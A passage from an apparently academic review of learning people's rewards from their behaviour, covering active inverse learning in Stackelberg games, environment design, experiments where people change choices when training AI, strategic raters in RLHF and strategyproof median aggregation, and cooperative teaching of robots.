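| 100% | 98% | 73% | 9 |
| 0% | 12% | 73% | 5 |

*Active Inverse Learning in Stackelberg Trajectory Games* (2023) applies this principle to games in which each player chooses a whole trajectory, such as a vehicle's path. One player has a short list of hypotheses about the other's objective and chooses a trajectory for which the hypotheses predict responses as different as possible.

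Usually the learner has no such list and has to estimate the payoffs. Partners who always or never contribute are then not always the most informative. To estimate how much more Ana gains when her partner contributes, with a standard error of 1, the learner needs about 66 decisions with a partner who always contributes and 66 with one who never does. If the first partner contributes only 70 per cent of the time, 42 decisions with each partner are enough. Ana almost always contributes with a partner who always does, so those choices reveal little about her payoffs. The best partners depend on the payoffs being estimated, so the learner has to alternate between estimating payoffs and choosing partners.

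### A leader and a follower

Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi study this problem in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*. They use a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy μ and a follower responds to it. The follower knows μ and applies the noisy-choice rule to her average payoffs under it. Because the leader announces μ, the learner doesn't have to guess what the follower expects.

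The leader wants to know the follower's reward so that it can choose a good policy. Suppose Ana's partner is the leader. He gains 3 when she contributes and loses 1 when he does. His best policy is to contribute about 80 per cent of the time, which brings him 2.03 a round on average. Ben contributes equally often whatever his partner does, so a leader paired with Ben should never contribute. If the leader mistakes Ana for Ben and never contributes, he gets only 0.36 a round, 1.67 less than under his best policy.

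Bergerault and colleagues judge a learned reward by this loss. Their corresponding standard, strategic identifiability, requires the data to determine the true reward well enough for the leader to choose a nearly optimal policy, even if the data don't single out that reward exactly.

### Why one policy can leave a lasting loss

Even this weaker standard can be impossible to meet when the leader never changes its policy. The proof constructs two followers who behave identically under that policy but require opposite decisions.

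Suppose the leader has been contributing half the time and now considers contributing with probability q. The first follower gains q − ½ by contributing, so she contributes more as q rises, while the second gains ½ − q and contributes less. At q = ½ neither gains anything by contributing and both contribute half the time, so no amount of data from that policy can distinguish them.

The leader gets 1 whenever the follower contributes. With β = 1, the leader does best by always contributing with the first follower and never contributing with the second, and either follower then contributes 62 per cent of the time. If the leader always contributes with the second follower, she contributes only 38 per cent of the time, and the leader earns 0.24 less per round than under its best policy. If it contributes half the time, it earns 0.12 less with either follower.

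For any q, the two followers' contribution rates add up to 1, whereas the best rates the leader could get from them add up to 1.24. Its losses in the two cases therefore always add up to 0.24, so it can't make both small. The same construction works for any fixed policy. Bergerault and colleagues conclude that no method that observes only one policy can guarantee, with a probability above one half, a loss below

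$$c_\beta=\tfrac13\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta}}-\tfrac12\right)$$

At β = 1 this is about 0.08 on a scale where the leader's payoff runs from 0 to 1.

### How the learner chooses its next policy

The algorithm assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, with unknown weights ω. Without a more economical description, each combination of the two players' actions can be its own feature. The learner proceeds as follows:

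1. Start with a set of policies that together provide some information about every weight the follower's behaviour can reveal. The learner can work these out before it has any data.
2. Estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, using every response so far.
3. Calculate what is still uncertain. The learner adds up the information from all the policies it has used, in a matrix G. Combinations of weights that have hardly affected the follower's choices have small values in G.
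4. For each possible new policy, calculate how much it would reveal about those combinations, and commit to the policy with the highest score.
5. Observe one response, then return to step 2.
6. After K rounds, choose the leader's best policy under the final estimate.

The score in step 4 is

$$\operatorname{Trace}\left(G^{-1} I_\mu(\hat\omega)\right),\qquad I_\mu(\hat\omega)=\beta^2\operatorname{Cov}_b\left[\psi_\mu(b)\right]$$

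Here ψ_μ(b) is the average of the features for response b under policy μ. The Fisher information matrix I_μ is large when the follower's likely responses differ in their features. Multiplying by the inverse of G gives more weight to whatever the learner has the least information about.

Suppose the learner has data on 100 decisions with the half-time partner and currently estimates that the person gains 1 whether or not the partner contributes. The data give a good estimate of the average of the two gains but almost no information about their difference. With a small constant of 0.1 added to G to make it invertible, one decision with a partner who never contributes, or with one who always does, scores about 100 times as high as another decision with the half-time partner. If the estimate later approaches Ana's true payoffs, the partner who never contributes becomes about six times as informative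 as the one who always does.

*Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality* (2025) also uses Fisher information to choose the leader's action. But it assumes that any two candidate rewards produce different behaviour under every action the leader could take, which isn't true for Ana and Ben.

### How fast the loss falls

Bergerault and colleagues prove that, after the initial stage and with high probability, the leader's loss is at most of order

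$$R_{\max}\,\frac{d}{\sqrt K}$$

leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on β and the size of the weights. R_max is the largest payoff the leader can get or lose. Halving the loss therefore takes about four times as many rounds.

They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. In their hard example, the leader has d actions and only one of them makes the follower slightly more likely to respond as the leader wants. With K rounds to divide among d actions, the learner can't test all of them thoroughly, and it will miss an effect of order √(d/K). For every method, some version of this game leads to an expected loss of at least

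$$\frac{R_{\max}}{44}\sqrt{\frac dK}$$

provided that d is at least 32 and K at least 4d. With 32 features and 3,200 rounds, this is only about 0.2 per cent of R_max.

The two results agree on how the loss falls with more data but differ on how it grows with the number of features. The paper also states an expected loss of order √(d/K), which would close the gap, but it derives this from a high-probability bound that supports only d/√K.

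The guarantee's main practical weakness is the length of the initial stage. It grows exponentially with β and the size of the weights, because a follower who rarely makes mistakes reveals little until the learner finds a policy that makes her nearly indifferent.

### Tests in simulated games

The simplest test has a leader with m actions, of which only the first affects the follower's choices. If the leader takes it, a follower with β = 2 and a true weight of 1 gives the response the leader wants 88 per cent of the time, so the leader gets 0.88 on average. Every other action always gives the leader 0.75. An experimenter who knew which action affected the follower would keep using it. With 20 actions, using each equally often provides about 1/170 as much information per round as always using the first. Bergerault and colleagues found that their algorithm learned the weight quickly, while learners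 that picked policies at random did not, and that the difference grew with m.

The more realistic test simulates rangers and poachers in Lobéké National Park in Cameroon, using a benchmark built from recorded elephant movements. The rangers choose probabilities for 23 patrol schedules of ten steps each, and a poacher then chooses one of 23 locations. A location's value to the poacher falls by up to two thirds, depending on how thoroughly the patrols cover it. The learner has to estimate three weights, for coverage, the location's value and the product of the two.

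Over 50 repetitions, the algorithm roughly matched or outperformed all the alternatives at choosing patrols. Its advantage was clearest when the rangers used the learned reward for ten new objectives, such as protecting particular parts of the park. The algorithm chooses patrols based only on how the poacher would respond, not on what the rangers want, which may be why the learned reward was useful for other objectives. For the rangers' original objective, a learner that watched responses to a single patrol policy came close, but it had the advantage of starting with an optimal policy.

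The park is also an easy case for learning from one policy, because a poacher with 23 options provides 22 comparisons between locations, normally enough to determine three weights. The experiment therefore shows that choosing patrols can make learning more efficient, but not that choosing them overcomes the impossibility result. The experiment also doesn't test the guarantee as stated. The formula for the initial stage, without its constants and logarithms, gives roughly 100,000 responses for this game, but the simulations used 50 or none. The simulated poacher also followed the assumed noisy-choice rule exactly, with a β that the learner knew.

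### Changing the environment instead of the company

When the observed person acts alone, the learner can change her surroundings. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022) used mazes with three goals and patches of lava in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In any one maze, a competent person goes to the nearest goal, so watching her again reveals nothing about the other two. Their method keeps a range of plausible rewards. For each maze it could build, it finds the plan that would do best on average across those rewards. It then picks the maze where that plan would fall furthest short of what someone who knew the true reward could achieve. The method therefore ignores uncertainty that would not affect performance in any available maze.

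After three mazes, with two demonstrations in each, the method found all three goals and most of the lava. Three randomly generated mazes did not reveal all the goals, and some of them had no route to a goal.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested a version of the method on a continuous maze and three simulated robots. The table shows performance in environments the learner had not seen, on a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 100 (the expert's level). Every learner received 50 demonstrations.

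| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using random environments instead of a single one added 14 points on average, and choosing the environments carefully added another 6. Single results had standard errors of up to 13 points, so the evidence is stronger for using varied environments than for choosing them carefully. On Swimmer, copying the expert's actions scored 130, so learning a reward did not help there.

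Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) added a guarantee for the single-agent case in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner first cycles through the available environments, then picks whichever offers the most new information. Its loss falls in proportion to 1/n over n rounds, and it needed as few as one-fifth of the demonstrations used by the methods they compared it with.

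This is faster than the 1/√K of the leader-follower game because the two results measure different losses. Villin and colleagues measure how much a plan based on the learned reward would lose by the person's own standards, and a small departure from her best plan loses very little. A leader may instead have to choose between two quite different policies whose values differ by about as much as the estimation error.

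### Changes that nobody designed

Outside a laboratory, a learner often has to rely on whatever changes occur, such as a subsidy or a new member of the group. Only some of these changes help distinguish between rival explanations. Suppose four neighbours each give 3 to the garden fund. They may care only about the total, with θ = 12, or only about the act of giving, with θ = 3.

| Change | If they care about the total | If they care about the act of giving |
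|---|---|---|
| The council refunds half of everyone's gifts | Each gives 6 | Each gives 6 |
| The council refunds half of one neighbour's gifts | She gives 24, the others 0 | She gives 6, the others 3 |
| A fifth neighbour with the same values joins | Each gives 2.4 | Each gives 3 |

The first and third rows assume that neighbours who care about the total split it evenly. A general refund doubles giving under both explanations, so observing it doesn't help a learner tell which is right. Refunding only one neighbour's gifts quickly distinguishes the two. A new neighbour also distinguishes them, but a difference of 0.6 is easy to miss in noisy data.

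Natural changes rarely occur at random. The council may introduce a refund because giving has already fallen, and someone who moves into the building may have chosen it for its garden. A learner that attributes everything that happens afterwards to the refund or the newcomer will misjudge what the neighbours want.

### A design for a public goods game

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by assigning the changes at random. In the linear public goods game with four players, 20 tokens each and a return of 0.4, four changes would distinguish between the main explanations for giving.

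| Change | Keep the same | Giving changes if people | Giving stays the same if people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group size, from 4 to 8 | The return of 0.4 to every member | Care about each other person's payoff (gives more) | Care about the others' average payoff, or enjoy giving |
| Return to each of the others, from 0.4 to 0.8 | The giver's own return of 0.4 | Care about the others' payoffs (gives more) | Enjoy giving, or match what others give |
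| Partners' average gift, from 5 to 15 | Group size and returns | Are conditional cooperators (gives more) | Have a fixed altruism weight, or enjoy giving |
| Anonymity, by hiding who gave what | A single round with strangers | Care how they look to others (gives less) | Care about the payoffs or the act of giving |

A player with an altruism weight of 0.3 towards each other person loses 0.24 for every token she gives in a group of four, counting her concern for the others. In a group of eight, she gains 0.24. If the weight applies to the others' average payoff instead, she loses 0.48 in both groups. Varying the group size therefore tests whether the weight applies to each person's payoff or to the average, which dictator games leave open.

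In every row except the third, the experimenter should tell players the same average gift from the others. Otherwise, a higher return could lead players to expect larger gifts from the others, and conditional cooperators would give more for that reason alone. The announcement must be true, which the experimenter can ensure by grouping each player with people who have already chosen. The strategy method would serve the same purpose in the third row.

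Running all sixteen combinations would be expensive, and some would reveal little. In *Fast Model-Selection through Adaptive Design of Experiments Maximizing Information Gain*, Balietti, Klein and Riedl (2018) automated the choice of design for a two-player game in which they could adjust the largest payoff and the probability that the game was in one of two states. For each of 400 possible designs, they calculated how much the data would differ under three models of human play, then looked for the design with the greatest difference. Designs proposed by economics experts cost more and distinguished the models less well.

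Balietti and colleagues ran five versions of the game and compared three models. An equilibrium model did best overall, but not in every version. They then added a simple model of learning from past rewards, and it beat all three. An experiment designed to tell the candidate models apart can't show that the right model is missing from the list, although it is a useful warning when different models do best in different versions.

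### What probing costs, and what it leaves unknown

The guarantees cover only the loss from the final decision, not losses during testing. When Ana's partner tests her by never contributing, he gets 0.36 per round instead of the 2.03 he could have had. A precise estimate would take 42 such rounds, and he would lose about 70 in all. About six rounds would be enough to tell her from Ben. Rangers who leave an area unguarded to see how poachers respond could lose elephants.

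Ana may also notice that her partner has stopped contributing as a test. She may resent this and withhold her own contributions even after he resumes, so the learner would be measuring her values after the test had offended her. If she realises that her responses determine how he will treat her later, she also has a reason to change them deliberately.

Errors in the assumed model of behaviour affect the choice of situations as well as the estimates. Villin and colleagues show that their guarantee still holds when the person departs from the assumed behaviour, for instance because the learner has the wrong β, but with an extra error proportional to the reward she gives up by doing so. Collecting more demonstrations doesn't remove this error.

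Finally, a learned reward can be good enough for one decision but still far from the person's true reward. In the test with m actions, the leader makes the right choice whenever its estimate of the follower's weight is above 0.55, so estimates of 0.6 and 5 work as well as the true weight of 1. If the safe payoff were 0.95 instead of 0.75, the estimate of 5 would lead it to the wrong choice. In *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues report the related problem that naively learned rewards produce undesirable behaviour with players who were not present in training.

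Letting the follower choose her partner can reveal how much she likes what the leader does, apart from her own response, which even the best choice of policies can't reveal. In the Stag Hunt, the hunter who gets an extra 9 whenever her partner hunts hare would pick someone who always hunts hare, and the hunter without it would pick someone who always hunts stag. In *Institutional Preferences in the Laboratory* (2025), participants made this kind of choice by playing two simple games and then deciding which one they preferred. The experimenters built eight games in which stability, efficiency and fairness varied independently, and paired them so that participants had to give up one of these properties for another.

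## When people know that a system is learning from them

A person who knows that a system is learning from her has reason to consider both what an action brings her now and how it changes what the system does later. Suppose the manager of the stairwell assigns cleaning to whoever seems to mind dirt the most, and the resident's neighbour is away. A sweep is worth 5 − 2 = 3 to her, so under the noisy-choice rule with β = 1 she would sweep 95 per cent of the time. If each sweep also earns her extra duties worth −4 to her, its total value is −1, and she sweeps 27 per cent of the time. A learner that ignores her awareness infers that a clean stairwell is worth 1 to her instead of 5.

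More generally, she chooses as if the value of an action were

$$Q(a)+s\,T(a)$$

where Q(a) is its value apart from the learner, T(a) is what she would gain if the system learned from her alone, and s is her share of the training data. In the example, T is −4 for a sweep and s is 1. If the manager pools the records of 40 residents, s drops to 1/40, a sweep is worth 2.9, and she goes back to sweeping about 95 per cent of the time. Pooling data therefore seems to be an easy remedy. However, it can also change how people behave in a way that the formula leaves out.

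### Sharing responsibility for what a system learns

In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) had 127 people make 30 dictator-game choices each. In every choice, one option gave the dictator at least as much money as the other. They paid out one of the 30 choices at random. They also trained a standard machine-learning algorithm on the choices and let it make a 31st, which counted for half of each person's earnings from the games. Everyone knew this in advance. The four conditions differed in whose choices trained the algorithm. The percentages in the table cover only the games in which the two people's interests conflicted.

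| What the dictator's choices trained | Dictators | Selfish choices | Weight on the partner when ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own pair's algorithm, alone | 34 | 66.0% | 0.394 |
| Her own pair's algorithm, with 99 other people | 29 | 80.3% | 0.253 |
| An algorithm for two pairs, with one other person | 34 | 80.1% | 0.246 |
| Another pair's algorithm, alone | 30 | 68.5% | 0.382 |

The last column gives the weight w from the Charness–Rabin model. The corresponding altruism weight, λ = w/(1 − w), falls from 0.65 for people who trained the algorithm alone to 0.34 for those who shared the task with 99 others. A learner would infer that people in the second group cared roughly half as much about their partners, although the experimenters assigned people to the groups at random.

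Money does not easily explain the difference. When the dictator trains her own pair's algorithm, a generous choice costs her more in the 31st game but also brings her partner more, so the trade-off between her earnings and her partner's stays the same. Klockmann and colleagues argue that sharing the training gives people an excuse to be selfish, because they feel less responsible for the result. In the last condition, which tests this, dictators earned nothing from what their algorithm learned but were solely responsible for it, and they behaved much like the dictators in the first condition.

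With about 30 people in each condition, that similarity is weak evidence by itself. The 95 per cent interval for the difference between the first and last conditions runs from about −10 to +15 percentage points, so money could still have a large effect. The last condition differs from the one with 99 other people by 12 points, or about 2.1 standard errors. Dictators had little or no monetary interest in their training data in both of these conditions, so this comparison supports the explanation based on responsibility more directly.

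The effect of sharing does not seem proportional to a person's influence. Dictators who supplied half the data were as selfish as those who supplied one per cent. Changing the value of s in the formula would not reproduce this.

It is also unclear which condition comes closest to people's ordinary values, because the experiment had no group whose choices were not used for training. Solely responsible dictators gave their partner's payoff a slightly positive weight even when they had less than their partner, which Klockmann and colleagues describe as unusual for such experiments. Sole responsibility may therefore have made people more generous than usual, rather than shared responsibility making them more selfish.

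Dictators' choices also correlated with their expectations. Among those who trained another pair's algorithm, the fitted share of selfish choices was about 90 per cent for dictators who expected the algorithm deciding for them to be selfish in all three test cases, and 49 per cent for those who expected it to be selfish in none. This may be only because selfish people expect others to be selfish. The correlation was weaker among those who shared the task with 99 people, but the difference could be due to chance.

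### Giving up money to train a fairer system

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) tested whether responders in the ultimatum game reject unfair offers more often when an AI system will learn from their choices. Each participant saw 24 offers of $1 to $6 out of $10. Half were labelled as coming from other people and half as from an AI.

In the first experiment, 110 participants learned that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and 103 heard nothing about training. The first group rejected more offers of $3 or less. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations.

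People in that group could have been protecting their own future earnings, so the second experiment added a group of 107 people who trained an AI that only others would meet. Another 127 people expected to meet the AI they trained, and 101 were told nothing about training. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the group told nothing about training, by 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and did not differ significantly from each other. They also rejected somewhat more offers that Treiman and colleagues classed as fair, mostly offers of 4 dollars.

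A learner can easily misread these rejections. Suppose a woman would pay 2 dollars to avoid the insult of a 3-dollar offer, so she would normally accept the offer. If making the AI fairer is worth another 2 dollars to her, she rejects it. A naive learner then infers that she would pay at least 3 dollars to avoid the insult, because it overlooks that she also wants to protect strangers from bad offers.

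Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5 per cent of their earnings from one randomly chosen round, so a 3-dollar offer was worth 15 cents if its round was chosen and about 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to train the AI at higher stakes. They also showed only the training groups a picture of a webcam in every round as a reminder, so some of the effect could come from feeling watched rather than from wanting to train the AI. Participants did not know how the AI would use their choices, so they may have had different ideas of what a rejection would teach it.

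Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five further studies in which people changed their behaviour to instil routines into AI. According to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis), each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, and the change persisted after people heard that their choices no longer trained the AI. Kool suggests that the new behaviour may have become a habit, or that the experiment brought out an existing tendency to reject unfair offers. Either way, announcing that training has ended is not enough to recover people's ordinary behaviour, so a separate group that never hears about training provides a better baseline.

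When people make choices to teach an AI, those choices can hide how they treat one another but still reveal how they want the AI to behave, which may matter more to a designer. But if the designer wants to predict how people would respond to an offer from a neighbour, training on these choices will give the wrong prediction.

### Raters who exaggerate

People who train a system together may want different things from it. Suppose five raters say how long they want a chatbot's answers to be, on a scale that starts at 0. Four want 4 and one wants 6. If they all report honestly and the system uses the average, the result is 4.4. The rater who wants 6 can get it by reporting 14, since (4 × 4 + 14)/5 = 6. If the system used the median instead, the result would be 4 whatever she reported.

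The other four raters may adjust their reports in response. If the scale stops at 20, the only equilibrium under averaging is for the fifth rater to report 20 and the others to report 0. The average is then 4, which suits the majority, so the outcome looks reasonable. But none of the reports matches what anybody wants, and a learner that treated them as sincere would infer far more disagreement than there is.

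A larger pool of raters limits how much one person can shift the average by exaggerating. Among 100 raters, changing one report from 6 to 20 raises the average by only 0.14. However, the experiment on shared responsibility suggests that a large pool may also make people care less about what the system learns.

Chatbot developers usually ask raters to compare answers rather than give a number. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the learner fits a reward function to these comparisons, usually with the noisy-choice rule, and then trains the system to earn a high reward. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when raters answer strategically. It assumes that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, that every rater judges a fixed set of pairs, and that a strategic rater answers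 as if she had different weights. The system tries to maximise the raters' average reward.

In one of their examples, one rater cares only about warmth and another only about brevity. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, while answer B scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on brevity. With honest ratings, A has a total reward of 1 and B has 0.75, so the system chooses A. If the first rater pretends to dislike brevity as much as she likes warmth, A's total falls to 0.5 and B's stays at 0.75. The system then chooses B, which raises her true reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0. A method that maximises the reward of the worst-off rater can be manipulated in the same way.

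A single strategic rater can do much more damage than this. Suppose four honest raters each get 1 from answer A and nothing from answer B, while a fifth gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. If B has some feature that nobody cares about, the fifth rater can claim to give it a weight of 4.1. B then beats A by 4.1 to 4, and the true total falls from 4 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues use this construction to show that the loss can be almost as large as the scale of rewards allows. The manipulation works because one rater can claim a stronger preference than all the others have together. A tighter limit on the weights would prevent this.

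When raters compare answers, they can claim a strong preference by choosing consistently. Someone who gives a feature a weight of 1 picks the answer that has it 73 per cent of the time, if the answers are otherwise equal. To claim a weight of 4.1, they would have to pick it 98 per cent of the time. Even when nobody is acting strategically, a careful rater gets more influence than a careless one with equally strong preferences, because the learner can't distinguish a strong preference from a low error rate.

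### The price of honest reports

A method is strategyproof if no rater can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Letting one rater decide is strategyproof, because she has no reason to lie and the others have no influence. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no strategyproof method can guarantee a better result than letting one rater decide. In the worst case, with k raters, such a method achieves at most about 1/k of the best possible total reward.

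The proof turns the learner into a voting rule. Each possible answer gets its own feature, and each voter's ranking becomes a reward of 1 for her favourite answer, slightly less for her second choice and nearly 0 for the rest. If the learner is strategyproof, so is the voting rule. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from the 1970s shows that any strategyproof rule with three or more possible outcomes must always follow the same voter.

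Suppose there are ten raters, and this voter's favourite is everyone else's last choice, while her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The rule picks her favourite, which has a total reward of about 1, when her second choice has nearly 10. A rule that only ever chooses between the same two answers is no better, because sometimes nobody likes either of them.

Choosing the decisive rater by lottery doesn't solve the problem. Suppose ten raters each value a different favourite at 1, a shared second choice at nearly 1, and everything else at about 0. Whoever wins the lottery, the total value to the ten raters is about 1, while the shared second choice would have given nearly 10.

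These are worst cases. If raters agree on what they want, following only one of them does not make the outcome worse. The theorem shows that no method can guarantee both honesty and a good outcome for every set of preferences, so Kleine Buening and colleagues look for a restriction under which a method can come close to both.

### A median for each feature

Their restriction is that the system can set every feature independently, anywhere within its range. If warmth and brevity both run from −1 to 1, any combination of the two must be possible. The method, called the pessimistic median, then proceeds as follows:

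1. Estimate each rater's weights from her comparisons, along with a range of plausible values.
2. For each feature, find the median weight across raters. Since the weights are uncertain, do this for all the plausible combinations.
3. Score each policy by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
4. Choose the policy with the highest score.

If the learner knew the reported weights exactly, honesty would be the best strategy for raters. The system would set each feature to its maximum if the median weight was positive and to its minimum if it was negative. Suppose a rater wants more warmth. If the median is already positive, she has what she wants. If it is negative, raising her report would not change the median, because her report is already above it, and lowering her report could only hurt her. The same argument applies to every feature because the system can set each one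 independently.

Estimates complicate this, because an error can change the sign of a median, and a rater may gain by guarding against that. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with high probability, she can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by misreporting, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons she makes, and κ is large when her comparisons provide little information about some policies the system might choose. The comparisons have to cover every policy the system might choose, not just the best one, because she could try to steer the system towards any of them.

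The resulting policy falls short of the best possible average reward by at most the order of

$$\sqrt{\frac dk}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac dn}$$

leaving out logarithms, where κ* measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. To keep the second term constant when the number of raters doubles, each rater has to make four times as many comparisons, which is eight times as many in total.

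The first term also depends on the median being close to the average when there are many raters. The proof assumes this is generally true, but it holds only if the weights are spread fairly symmetrically. Suppose 60 of 100 raters give warmth a weight of 1 and the other 40 give it −2. The median is 1, so the system makes its answers as warm as possible, for an average reward of −0.2. Making them as cold as possible would give 0.2. Adding more raters in the same proportions wouldn't help. Because the median ignores how strongly people feel, it protects against exaggeration but also ignores the strength of sincere preferences.

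Features are also unlikely to be independent in practice. For example, a chatbot can't make an answer both much more thorough and much shorter. When features depend on each other like this, the guarantee of near-honesty no longer applies. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honest answers, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical.

### What is known about real raters

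The analysis of strategic raters is purely theoretical, and experiments have not settled how often paid raters exaggerate to steer a system. People do manipulate systems deliberately. Treiman and colleagues recall that Twitter users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to be racist in 2016, and that Microsoft had to shut it down within 16 hours. But those users were organised volunteers, not people paid to compare answers.

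Recent experiments raise the more basic question of whether raters have stable preferences to misreport. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91 per cent of the swaps went unnoticed. Someone who doesn't notice such a swap is unlikely to be following a careful strategy across hundreds of comparisons. In a separate test on reward models, Wu had to corrupt between one-sixth and one-third of the labels to halve the reward signal, but the usual measure of accuracy barely changed. A developer relying on that measure could therefore miss a good deal of manipulation.

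Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgement of harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts and also moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Removing these raters is sensible if their answers are mostly noise. But a rater who exaggerates is unusually consistent, so the filter would keep her, and her answers would make up a larger share of the remaining data.

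*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports the experiment closest to strategic rating. Participants compared pairs of driving videos, supposedly to improve a self-driving car. The experimenters used priming to change participants' beliefs about what the car could do, and this changed which videos they preferred. Raters apparently consider both what they would like to see and what they think the learner can do with it. The final data included 138 of the 259 people who took part, so the result may apply mainly to attentive raters. The experiment also involved no conflict between raters, so it doesn't show that people exaggerate to outweigh one another.

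### Acting to teach

When a system serves only one person, she has no reason to mislead it and good reason to help it learn. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The paper shows that acting as she would alone is generally not her best strategy.

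In their example, the person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.51. If she were alone, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumes she acts this way, and starts by treating every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, ends up with a mean estimate of 0.75 for θ and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her. She loses 0.02 on her own two items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

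She does better by making one of each when θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. The robot then infers that θ is exactly 0.5, which is slightly wrong, but it still makes the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show in a simulated navigation task that teaching can also improve the robot's estimate. The robot learned little from an efficient route except where the highest reward was, while an instructive route passed through both areas of high reward.

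In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues solved larger games of this kind. In their solutions, the person teaches, the robot interprets her actions as teaching, and she gets a higher reward. Because these strategies were calculated, they show what people would gain by teaching well but not whether they do. The review *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* (2021) describes evidence from human demonstrations that IRL can benefit when people are trying to communicate as well as complete the task.

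### When the learner is wrong about teaching

A learner may wrongly assume that someone is teaching it, or that they are not. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which mistake is worse. In one of their examples, a robot has to learn whether it may cross the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is just walking takes the grass and the pavement equally often, while someone who is teaching always takes the grass. If the grass is not allowed, both take the pavement.

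Suppose the robot starts with even odds that the grass is allowed and sees a person take the pavement. It lowers the chance to one third if it assumes that she is just walking, and to zero if it assumes that she is teaching. If it wrongly assumes that she is teaching, it may rule out the truth, which no later observation can restore, whereas if it wrongly assumes that she is just walking, it is only less certain than it could be.

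Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry holds in any game where the person and the robot have the same payoff. Write their shared payoff as U with two subscripts. The first is 1 if the person teaches and 0 if she acts normally, and the second is 1 if the robot assumes teaching and 0 if it doesn't. The payoffs always rank as

$$U_{11}\ge U_{10}\ge U_{00}\ge U_{01}$$

The proof has one step for each inequality. When the person teaches, the robot's best response is to assume teaching, so dropping that assumption can't help. Teaching is meant to help a robot that doesn't expect it, so with such a robot, teaching works at least as well as acting normally. When the person acts normally, the robot's best response is to assume no teaching. Wrongly assuming that the person is teaching is therefore never better than wrongly assuming that they aren't.

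Milli and Dragan checked this with demonstrations by 60 people from an earlier experiment. Participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours was either safe or deducted 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would see their route and that they would also receive the learner's points as a bonus.

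As the theorem predicts, assuming that people were teaching when they were not gave significantly worse estimates than assuming they were not teaching when they were. More surprisingly, the robot that assumed no teaching did slightly better even with people who had been asked to teach, although that difference was not significant. In simulations where people taught exactly as the model specified, the robot that assumed teaching did better.

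Real people taught less consistently than the model. Of those with a reason to teach, only 70 per cent fit the teaching model better than the ordinary one. When this mixture was simulated, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching fell to 90 per cent, and the other robot's accuracy hardly changed. That drop is too small to explain the results with real people, so they must also have departed from the model in other ways.

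The list of possible rewards may have favoured the simpler robot. People who were teaching often walked in loops over safe tiles to show that the tiles were safe. A learner that considered that some colours might be worth points could have concluded that the people liked those tiles. None of the eight reward functions gave points for a colour, so neither robot could make this mistake. With a wider choice of rewards, ignoring teaching could lead to much worse errors.

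A better model of how people teach might seem to be the answer. Milli and Dragan tried one that allowed each person to mix teaching with ordinary behaviour. It predicted people's actions far better, but the robot's estimates of the reward did not improve. They also constructed a small data set in which one model makes the observed behaviour four times as probable as another, yet gives the true goals a lower joint probability, 12.5 per cent against 14.8 per cent. (The paper misprints an exponent in the second figure.)

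The better predictor in that example matches the observed behaviour exactly. It infers the goals less accurately because the learner assumes that the two possible goals are equally common, when one occurs twice as often as the other in the data. With the correct frequencies, it would also infer the goals more accurately. Improving a model of behaviour can therefore make the inferred values worse when something else in the learner is wrong, and researchers cannot detect this from the predictions alone.

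## Checking learned rewards against human play

Researchers can measure the error in a learned reward directly in a simulation, where they know the true reward. Nobody knows the true rewards of human players, so researchers have to judge the learned reward by indirect evidence, such as how well it predicts choices the learner has not seen.

### Two intentions in public goods games

Hausladen and colleagues applied IRL to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in repeated public goods games lasting 7, 10, 20 or 30 rounds. Earlier attempts to sort such players into types had left between 18.5 and 32 per cent in a residual group with labels like "confused" or "others". Hausladen and colleagues wanted to know whether these people were following a pattern nobody had modelled.

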